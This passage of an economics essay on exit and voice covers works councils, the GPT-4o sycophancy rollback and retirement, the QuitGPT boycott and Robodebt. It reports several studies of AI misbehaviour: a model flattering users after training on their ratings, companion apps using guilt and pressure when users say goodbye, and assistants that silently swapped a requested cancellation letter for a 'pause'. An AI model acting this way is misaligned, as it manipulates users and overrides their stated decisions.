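| Average wages | About 2 per cent higher, on weak evidence |

These figures understate the law's effect on the firms it covered, because about a third of the larger firms had shrunk below 150 employees by 1991. After adjusting for this, the law is estimated to have reduced departures without a new job by 5.7 points and raised productivity by about 13 per cent.

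Harju and colleagues use moves between employers as a stand-in for quits, and conclude that their results do not support the theory that voice reduces exit. That conclusion may be too strong, because the results do not rule out a 20 per cent reduction like the one at Shahi. About 9.7 per cent of workers moved to another employer each year, so such a reduction would be 1.9 percentage points, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.3. Unemployment in Finland also rose from 3.5 to about 16.5 per cent during a deep recession, so unhappy workers had few other jobs to go to.

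The fall in departures by workers with no new job to go to is more interesting, because most of these were probably layoffs, which managers decide. If so, employers changed their behavior, which the Indian experiment did not show. Representatives said avoiding layoffs was one of their main goals, and some described working with management during the recession to save jobs. Harju and colleagues suggest that the talks helped because managers knew more than workers about how badly a firm was doing. Workers have good reason to doubt an employer who says jobs must be cut, but they may believe a colleague who has seen the accounts.

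The rise in productivity suggests that managers also had something to gain from these conversations. Voice may work without much bargaining power when both sides benefit from better information. Wage disputes are different because owners usually lose what workers gain. The representatives thought they had little influence over wages.

However, collective agreements already covered about 95 per cent of Finnish workers, and most firms had shop-floor representatives. The 1991 law added a forum for discussion where unions could already bargain, so its success does not show that a council would work in a factory without a union. A Chinese car manufacturer instead tried to give managers a reason to listen by making their pay depend partly on workers' evaluations. Harju and colleagues cite that experiment and the Indian ones as evidence that voice can raise job satisfaction and reduce quits.

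### An AI system that asks for complaints

Some employers now use AI systems to collect and sort what their workers say. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose to test one at a global consulting firm by randomly assigning about 2,000 consultants to three groups. The first group would have no organized way to speak up, the second would have surveys and a human coach, and the third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The researchers plan to follow them for three to six months. The paper, dated February 2026, describes the design and expected findings but has no results yet.

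Tamme and Levin expect the AI agent to be better at gathering suggestions and perhaps worse at making people feel heard. They plan to measure well-being, the number of suggestions each consultant makes and the number the firm carries out. The main outcome is each consultant's performance rating. A better rating would not show that the firm had responded to anyone, since the survey at Shahi improved attendance even though managers did not know the answers. The number of suggestions carried out is a much closer measure of responsiveness. If well-being rises but that number does not, the AI agent will have had roughly the same effect as the survey at Shahi.

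The count also has weaknesses. A firm may adopt a faster way to prepare slides but ignore every request for shorter hours, so it matters whose problem each suggestion solves. If a project team adopts one consultant's idea, colleagues in the other groups benefit too, which would hide some of the effect. And because the researchers need to link each consultant's answers to her ratings, she may be less frank than a garment worker who had been promised confidentiality, even if her managers never see the link.

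Tamme and Levin also cite research by Romney and colleagues on 555 occasions over four years when employees spoke up. The organization carried out about 83 per cent of the suggestions it treated as urgent, compared with an average of 71 per cent. This suggests that employers act on what workers tell them, at least where they have set up a formal process. We cannot tell from these figures how many of the changes managers would have made anyway.

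### What workers can withhold

A garment worker at Shahi can quit, and replacing her costs the company about $300. Avoiding that cost justifies a cheap survey, but not a raise for everyone. Workers who stop work together can threaten a much larger loss, because the company also loses their output and cannot train hundreds of replacements in a week. The Finnish representatives also had knowledge that managers wanted. That knowledge is harder to replace than labour, and they could use it without anyone leaving.

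Workers have less bargaining power if their employer can get the task done without them. The Shahi survey paid for itself only because it reduced quitting among workers who were expensive to replace. If replacing a worker had cost less than about $140, the same reduction in quitting would not have covered the survey's cost. If a machine could do a worker's job for less than her wage, the company would lose its financial reason to ask how she felt, just as a ruler with plenty of oil revenue has little financial reason to consult taxpayers.

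Workers' knowledge may give them influence for longer, but they can lose that influence by sharing what they know. A consultant who tells an AI agent every week how her team could work faster might get better projects as a result, or might help the firm manage with fewer consultants. Her bargaining position is strongest before she explains, but the weekly conversations give her no obvious moment to ask for something in return.

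Partial automation can also give some workers more bargaining power. If machines did all the sewing and ten people kept them running, those ten could stop the whole factory, and replacing them would probably cost far more than $300 each. The people who used to sew could no longer pressure the company by quitting or striking, so they would have to rely on its customers, on the government that sets its minimum wage, or on the ten who still had jobs.

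## ChatGPT users and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

A company that automates its workers' jobs still needs customers. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, clashed with its customers three times over GPT-4o, the AI model that most of them used by default until August 2025. It gave way in April and August 2025, but not in February 2026.

### An update that flattered people

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users, AI experts and former technology executives soon complained that the new version praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it supported even delusions and destructive plans. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The Decoder's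 *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. During part of a model's training, OpenAI scores its responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. People sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI concluded that the new scores, together with other changes, had weakened the scoring that kept flattery in check. Ratings are a quick form of voice, so customers had helped cause the problem that their public complaints then exposed.

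A few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Afterwards it promised to test new versions for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch.

These complaints changed how the system itself behaved, which is unusual for customer protests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Customers were asking for something OpenAI said it wanted, since its published rules for its models already discouraged flattery. The company still had the earlier version and could restore it in about a day.

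### Removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. It wanted to spare people from having to choose from a confusing list. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period. People who opened an old conversation with GPT-4o got replies from GPT-5 instead. Plans for large organizations and universities kept the older models for 60 days, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

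Users protested on Reddit and X, many of them using the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit that the company would restore the model for subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan. He added that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users but not for free users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it again.

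In *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, admitted that dropping GPT-4o at once had been a mistake and said he was surprised by how attached people were to it. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

### What the protesters wanted

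In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the protest's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked any of ten themes it contained. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6 per cent that did both. Some people wrote that they were grieving, and one said that a companion called Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o. Nearly 60 per cent of the posts fitted none of the ten themes.

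Lai also asked whether losing the choice of model turned private unhappiness into a demand for rights. Lai used a computer to search each post for words about lost choice, users' rights, and grief or friendship. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. There was no clear difference between the two groups in words about grief or friendship.

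The link with rights was strongest where people used words such as "forced" or "imposed".

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Share using the language of rights |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Openly | 41 | 14.6% |
| As something OpenAI forced on users | 31 | 51.6% |

The jump in the last row comes from 16 posts, and Lai calls it suggestive. Someone who writes that OpenAI forced a model on her will probably also mention consent, whatever made her join the protest. Lai nevertheless concludes that the removal of choice was a key catalyst, which a comparison of wording can't show. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, all of which used a campaign's hashtag, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

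Few posts mentioned moving to another service. Lai explains this in Hirschman's terms. People who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o could not take it to a competitor, so exit would have meant losing it anyway, and voice was their only remaining option. They were loyal, in Hirschman's sense, to the model rather than to OpenAI.

Users still had a limited form of exit, however. Willison noted that OpenAI still sold GPT-4o through its API, which lets other companies build its models into their products. A user could leave ChatGPT and find the same model in another company's app. Lai suggests that vendors should make such moves easier when they withdraw a companion-like model, for example by keeping it available as an option or letting people carry parts of the relationship to another model.

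### The retirement in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January. OpenAI (2026) justified the removal by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered more warmth, better help with creative work and a choice of conversational styles. The company credited the August protesters with shaping those improvements and acknowledged that some people would find the loss frustrating. The #Keep4o campaign did not get the model back a second time.

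Altman had promised plenty of notice, and it is not clear that fifteen days was enough. When OpenAI announced further retirements that May, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for another model, o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If the August protest led to these longer notice periods, the protesters won something that outlasted GPT-4o, but OpenAI had other reasons to avoid surprising its customers.

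### Why OpenAI gave way in August but not in February

The number of people affected fell each time. The April update changed the default model for a service with 500 million weekly users. In August, the removal of GPT-4o affected everyone who had been using it, though OpenAI later described those who persuaded the company to restore it as a "subset" of its paying users. By January, only one user in a thousand chose GPT-4o on a given day.

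The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how much subscribers cared. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, the total includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, the same people would make up 2 per cent of subscribers. The figure also shows how many people used the model, not how many would cancel without it.

OpenAI also seems to have treated paying customers better, but not in every case. In August it restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, and it had given organizations 60 days' grace before anyone protested. Organizations again got longer in 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Like the Wallenberg family in Sweden, the most valuable customers could get good terms without visibly complaining. In April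 2025, however, free users got the earlier version back first. OpenAI could restore that version without keeping an extra model running, so it had little reason to reserve the remedy for people who paid.

Safety is the hardest explanation to judge. Around the start of August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it still restored the model. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI said it would move conversations showing acute distress to GPT-5 if the user had selected certain other models. These events gave OpenAI more reason to withdraw GPT-4o.

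Yet the January announcement did not cite safety as a reason for the retirement, and OpenAI kept selling the model through its API. A company that thought GPT-4o too dangerous for anyone would have withdrawn it there too. OpenAI may have worried mainly about lonely people in long personal conversations, or preferred not to criticize its own product during a lawsuit. Safety concerns may therefore have contributed to the decision, but there is stronger evidence that declining use did.

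Uncertainty may be another reason, since it protects people who are bluffing in Clark and colleagues' game. In August OpenAI had just removed a popular model and could not know how many subscribers would cancel. The company restored it, which satisfied the protesters, and watched who used it. Five months later OpenAI had that information, and many of the users who only wanted a warmer tone had presumably switched to the newer models. The people who still refused to switch were a small group, and many of them had said publicly that nothing could replace GPT-4o. Those statements made their distress believable but made their threat to move to a competitor less believable.

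### Complaints to airlines

OpenAI does not publish enough about complaints and cancellations to test these explanations properly. Economists have better data on US airlines. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman compared more than four million tweets to or about seven large airlines from 2012 to 2014 with official records of late flights. People complained more when an airline became less punctual. The increase was larger where the airline ran a large share of local flights, and airlines were more likely to answer customers from those places.

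The researchers offer an explanation for why a dominant airline responds to complaints even though its passengers have few alternatives. An airline with little competition can charge more, so it loses more if a regular passenger stops flying with it. It therefore has a reason to make amends, and passengers who expect this have a reason to complain. Where several airlines compete, each earns less from a passenger, and an unhappy passenger can book with another airline.

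In terms of the earlier game, dominance raises L, the value of keeping the customer, and lowers E, her gain from leaving. This explanation works only if she can still leave, for example by driving or taking an inconvenient flight with a competitor. The result fits Hirschman's expectation that people speak up more where leaving is hard, which the British experiment with family doctors did not support. The airline study has the advantage that its passengers were complaining about real delays. But the researchers counted replies, and an airline can apologize without reducing its delays.

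GPT-4o's most devoted users felt they had nowhere else to go and complained loudly, like passengers at an airport with one airline. The airline study suggests that a company listens to captive customers when it earns more from them. OpenAI probably did not earn more from these users, since it charged them the same $20 as other Plus subscribers and had to keep an old model running for them.

### Apps that answer a goodbye

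If a user tells a chatbot that she is leaving, the product itself can try to change her mind, unlike when a dissatisfied airline passenger books with another carrier.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this on six apps that offer people a virtual friend, partner or source of support. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with each companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They repeated this 200 times per app and read every reply. In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, produced no such replies.

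To find out whether such replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five replies modelled on those in the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

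| The companion's reply | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer before she goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| It complains that she is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
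| It pleads that it exists only for her | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect when the companion hinted at something unsaid, and anger led people to send more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m.

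The threat of exit gives companies a reason to drop the cruder replies, because people who read about the grabbed arm or the desperate plea were much more inclined to quit. It gives them almost no reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. Customers who don't notice that an app is delaying them won't complain about it either.

The extra time was short, and nobody in these experiments was trying to cancel a subscription. The researchers also recorded what the apps wrote but not why they wrote it. Four of the five manipulative apps let people chat with various characters, including some created by other users, and a character may be possessive because its creator wanted drama. But companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions profit from longer use, so they have less reason to correct this behavior.

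Vendors can choose to reduce such behavior. In March 2026 OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". OpenAI did not say in the release notes whether users had complained, but it had made another update earlier that month in response to feedback about tone.

### An assistant that changed the letter

AI systems can also interfere when a user asks for help leaving something else. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 American adults imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up. Each worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the company to other investors. When a major backer withdrew later in the story, the participants chose to pull out too, signed a statement saying so, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had written all the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned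 participants to different versions.

For 60 people, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter they had asked for, and 53 of them sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them about the change. The whole letter appeared on the screen, and people could ask for a correction. Forty-five sent it as it was, seven sent a genuine cancellation, and eight sent nothing. They were no more likely than the first group to think that the assistant had questioned their decision.

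Some of the 45 may have been happy with the result, since 34 chose suspension when Yang asked afterwards what they wanted. Even with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 people ended up preferring suspension, so many had not been firmly set on leaving. But 11 of the 45 still said they wanted to cancel, and the letter they had sent did not do that. Yang asked only after the letter had been sent, so the other 34 may have changed their minds before reading it or adopted its position afterwards.

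In other versions the assistant openly questioned the decision or asked permission to give its view. Fewer people, between 47 and 61 per cent, then sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a genuine cancellation. People could insist when the assistant resisted openly, whereas the altered letter was sent mostly because people did not object to it.

Yang's script matters more because some real models behave this way. In an earlier part of the study, six models each helped a simulated company founder think through selling shares to the public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models did as asked in only 9 of 90 attempts. In 45 they withheld the email, and in 36 they wrote one that announced a pause or delay. Since the decision came after a long conversation about going public, a cautious adviser might reasonably have asked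 whether it was final, but telling the board that the plan was merely on hold is harder to defend.

Neither task involved leaving the AI company, so a wish to keep a subscriber cannot explain these responses. According to Yang, the models gave the earlier conversation more weight than the new instruction. A system can therefore obstruct someone's exit even when the company gains nothing from it.

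A customer who notices the substitution can demand another letter or complain to a vendor that wants to keep her as a customer. In a real case, the start-up would also be affected, because it would keep waiting for $10,000 that the investor had decided to withdraw. The start-up might not be the vendor's customer and might never learn that an AI system had changed the letter.

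## Leaving an AI company on behalf of other people

Customers sometimes leave a company because of what it might do to people who have never dealt with it. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT, and it grew quickly after OpenAI agreed to supply the US defence department.

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces the campaign's start to donations of $12.5 million each that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made to a political fund supporting President Trump. Then, on 27 February, Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, lost its contract with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours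 later.

OpenAI said it had the same limits, but the contract language it published let the department use its system "for all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics thought this left room for mass surveillance.

### Uninstalls, pledges and new subscribers

The best evidence of people leaving comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February. From that Saturday until 3 March, the daily average was three times that of the previous 30 days. We can't tell from these percentages how many people uninstalled the app. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US that same Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer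 (2026).

QuitGPT's own totals are much weaker evidence. TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions. The campaign later claimed 2.5 million participants, but according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, this included people who had only promised to stop or had shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had left, they would have been less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

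The surge in uninstalls seems to have faded within about two months. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were 413 per cent above the previous year's level in March and 132 per cent above it in April. ChatGPT had grown from about 500 million weekly users to 900 million over that year, so uninstalls would have risen by about 80 per cent even if each user were no more likely to leave. Adjusting roughly for this growth, uninstalls were still nearly three times the expected level in March, but only about 30 per cent above it in April.

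It is harder to tell how many subscribers switched to Claude. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports, from card payments by about 28 million US consumers, that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. The steepest rise began in late January, a month before OpenAI's deal, and Anthropic had also launched new products and advertised heavily. Accounts of the card data differ on the size of the growth, which The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) put at 75 per cent from January to June. Some new Claude subscribers may also have kept paying for ChatGPT. The deal probably caused most of the uninstalls, which followed it closely, but the subscription figures do not show how much money OpenAI lost.

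### What changed in the agreement

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI said that it and the department had agreed to add that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The restriction also covers tracking Americans through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. According to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*, Sam Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

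The timing suggests that the backlash mattered, but OpenAI can't have lost much revenue by then. Most people who cancelled that weekend had already paid for the month, and free users had no subscription to cancel. OpenAI may have feared larger losses later. It may also have worried about its staff, since Townhall reported signatures from almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees. OpenAI also said that the department had never intended to use its tools for domestic surveillance. If so, the department gave up little by agreeing to the new wording.

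The amendment was a limited response. OpenAI changed the terms of sale for its system, but outsiders cannot check whether the department's conduct changed, because the department uses the system for classified work. OpenAI says it can check, because the system runs on its cloud and its own staff with security clearances are involved. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave unclear what happens if the department collects Americans' data while investigating someone else.

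The amendment did not protect people outside the United States from surveillance, and it left the terms on weapons unchanged. Those terms forbid the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need software running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract does not allow. Americans who protested against surveillance of Americans were acting partly for themselves. Foreigners had to rely on other people's concern, and they gained least from the amendment.

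### Why a vote can succeed where a boycott fails

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) explain in *Exit versus Voice* why leaving on behalf of strangers often achieves little. In their model, companies' pollution spreads so widely that nobody notices her own share of the harm. Some people still care about others, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much. Someone with a λ of 0.1 gives a dollar of harm to strangers the same weight as losing ten cents of her own.

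Suppose 100 customers each buy one unit of a product. Each unit does $10 of harm to strangers, and a firm could prevent the harm by spending $4 more per unit. Many small firms compete, and together they always make 100 units. Each customer buys an eighth of a unit less if the price rises by $1 and an eighth more if it falls by $1. Now 20 of the customers refuse to buy the harmful version.

The clean version has to sell for $4 more than the harmful one, or no firm would gain from making it. With fewer buyers, the harmful version becomes 80 cents cheaper, so the other 80 customers buy 10 per cent more of it. The boycotters pay $3.20 more than before and buy 40 per cent less. Firms therefore sell 12 clean units and 88 harmful ones, and a boycott by a fifth of the customers has removed less than an eighth of the harm. In general,

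share of output that becomes clean = v − k × v × (1 − v)

where v is the share of customers who boycott, and k is the clean-up cost divided by the price rise that would make a customer stop buying altogether. Here k is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5.

Few customers would join such a boycott, because each pays more for the product while strangers get the benefit. In this example, a member of a 20-person boycott would stay only if her λ were at least 0.49, and the first person to boycott would need a λ of at least 0.6. Twenty people with a λ of 0.5 could therefore keep a boycott going, but none would start one alone. If everyone's λ were below 0.3, no boycott could last. Selling shares in a harmful company has the same weakness, because other investors buy them at a slightly lower price.

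Now suppose that one company makes a million units and has 100,000 equal shareholders, who hold a binding vote on whether to clean up. Cleaning up would cost $4 million, or $40 per shareholder, and spare strangers $10 million of harm. For each shareholder, the net gain to everyone else is about $6 million, after subtracting what the other shareholders would pay. She votes to clean up if λ × 6,000,000 is more than 40, so valuing a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of a cent is enough. If everyone had a λ of 0.1, which is too low for any boycott, they would all vote to clean up.

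The vote succeeds because it makes every shareholder pay, including those who voted against it, much as a tax does. The model assumes people vote as if their own vote would decide the result. If most shareholders didn't care about strangers, the vote would fail, and a boycott by a committed minority might work better.

The size of each voter's stake also matters. In 1984 DuPont could have spent $19 million on burning a toxic chemical, but it released the chemical into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of harm. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have paid about 19 cents towards burning it. The Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, would have paid $3.8 million and, according to the model, would have preferred to pollute if its λ was below about 0.01. Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence that the family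 took part in the decision.

### Objections to the model

The boycott example assumes that other customers buy more when the boycotters leave, which is less likely with a chatbot. OpenAI sets its own price and does not have a fixed number of subscriptions to sell. If a subscriber leaves, no one who was waiting for a lower price takes her place, so OpenAI loses her $20 a month. The boycott model may therefore understate how much ChatGPT's customers can hurt OpenAI by leaving.

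But vendors can replace one another in the same way. Anthropic refused the military's terms, and the department had an agreement with OpenAI within hours. If protesters had forced OpenAI to withdraw, the department could have looked for a third vendor. To protect outsiders, customers would have to pressure every vendor able to do the work, or win terms that the department then applied to all of them. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to other AI companies.

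Broccardo and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their model is that it treats people's concern for others as fixed. A boycott can make news when a well-known person joins, and the coverage may persuade others to care. A shareholder vote usually gets less attention. QuitGPT may have done more good by telling people about the contract, an effect the model leaves out, than by taking revenue from OpenAI.

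Einer Elhauge, and later Hart and Zingales, pointed out that a takeover can undo a shareholder vote. Suppose a company is worth $50 million if it pollutes but $46 million after its shareholders vote to stop. A buyer offers $47 million and threatens to pay less to anyone who holds out. Each small shareholder sells because her refusal would not prevent the takeover. The buyer then resumes polluting and gains $3 million. Legal defences against unwanted takeovers now make this harder in the United States.

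A more basic problem is that many companies have no vote that ordinary people could win. Broccardo and colleagues mention Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, and privately held companies such as Koch Industries. OpenAI was also private, so an angry subscriber could not buy a share on the stock market and vote against the contract. Its employees may have been in a stronger position than its customers. In their model, a boycott by workers is more likely to succeed than one by customers if the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace.

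### When a protest protects people who stayed out of it

In economics, a spillover is an effect of a decision on people who took no part in it. In *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, Martin imagines a town where the law makes everyone eat lunch at the same Chinese restaurant. If one person gets permission to eat elsewhere, little changes, because no other restaurant will open at lunchtime for a single customer. As more people get permission, new restaurants open, and the old one has to improve to keep the customers who could leave. People who still have to eat there also get a better lunch.

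Martin adds that the last step depends on whether the restaurant can tell the two groups apart. If it can, it may serve good food to people who could leave and bad food to everyone else. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o for paying customers but not for free users. A vendor could respond to complaints about its use of strangers' photographs by refunding the customers who complain, which would not help the people in the photographs.

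In the dispute over surveillance, OpenAI could not easily satisfy the people who complained without protecting others too. It could not promise angry subscribers that the military would monitor only other people, and they might have rejected such a promise anyway. The new clause therefore covers all Americans, including those who had never used ChatGPT, but not people of other nationalities.

Martin thinks voice more often has the opposite effect, because people compete for limited attention and one person's influence reduces another's. QuitGPT may have had this problem, since the argument about surveillance could have drawn attention away from autonomous weapons and Brockman's donations. Martin's point applies less to people who want the same thing. Anyone the military might have monitored benefits from the new clause, no matter who persuaded OpenAI to add it.

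Leaving can also weaken later protests. If the people who cared most about the contract moved to Claude for good, OpenAI kept customers who were less likely to object to the next such contract, just as a public school loses the parents who complain when they move their children to private schools. But Anthropic gained those customers, which gives it a reason to keep its limits on military use and might encourage other vendors to adopt similar ones.

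### How often boycotts work

Broccardo and colleagues also review the evidence on boycotts, which is mixed and mostly old. In a 1985 study of 90 American boycotts, Monroe Friedman found that 24 had at least partly achieved their aims. Some of the targets might have changed anyway, and Friedman did not examine whether lost sales or bad publicity had persuaded them. Brayden King concluded in 2011 that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the media rather than by reducing demand for its products. OpenAI's response fits this conclusion, since it came before the company could have lost much revenue.

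Researchers disagree even on whether boycotts reduce sales. When France opposed the Iraq war in 2003, some Americans called for a boycott of French wine. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie found that sales fell by 26 per cent, while Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Either way, a fall in sales would have put little pressure on the French government, because winemakers do not decide foreign policy. QuitGPT had a better target, since OpenAI had signed the contract itself and could ask to change it.

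The evidence that shareholders can change companies is more recent. A 2021 study by Lakshmi Naaraayanan and colleagues found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals and greenhouse gases after environmental investors targeted them with shareholder proposals. But investors may target the firms most willing to change. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 20 per cent in the first half of 2021.

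### Which customers a vendor would miss

QuitGPT had several advantages that most campaigns on behalf of outsiders would lack. OpenAI had announced the contract publicly, and Anthropic's dispute with the government had already made news, so customers knew what to object to. They would be much less likely to hear about one person whom an AI system had harmed in private. They also had an alternative, because Claude offered a similar service, and EMARKETER reports that most of Claude's new subscribers chose a plan at the same $20 a month. Many customers also cared about other people, though perhaps more about Americans than about people abroad. Broccardo and colleagues expect people to care more about harm to their own community than to the world at large.

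Customers also have to matter to the vendor's revenue. According to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the contract was worth up to $200 million, about what 830,000 subscribers pay in a year at $20 a month. If all 17,000 people who signed QuitGPT's early pledge had cancelled a subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $4 million a year. The campaign later claimed 2.5 million people, and a third of them would have had to cancel subscriptions and stay away for a year to match the contract. The comparison is rough because it ignores OpenAI's costs and the contract may last longer than a year.

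The same contract would have been harder to challenge at a company that sold only to governments. The public would have had no subscriptions to cancel and could have pressured the company only through its staff, its investors, the courts or its government customers.

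## Robodebt and the right to contest an automated decision

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used averaged tax records to demand money back from people who had received welfare. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in his 2023 response to the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

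These people had more formal ways to object than most people affected by automated systems. They could ask the department to reconsider, appeal to an independent tribunal, complain to an ombudsman or go to court. Hundreds won their appeals, yet the government did not stop averaging until almost five years after its own lawyers' first warning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated why.

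Robodebt was a simple automated rule, with no machine learning. Its central step was to divide a year's earnings by 26.

### How averaging created false debts

Australians on income support receive a payment every fortnight, and the amount depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services checked the payments it made. The department took a person's earnings for the year from the tax office, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income she had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that her reports were correct. If she couldn't, it demanded money back.

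Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on a benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have left A$13,000 unreported.

To see what she would have to repay, suppose that the full benefit is A$560 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. With no income she is entitled to A$560, but with A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$110. The department therefore demands A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and she owes nothing. For someone who reported no income, the calculation is

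debt = n × r × (Y ÷ 26 − f)

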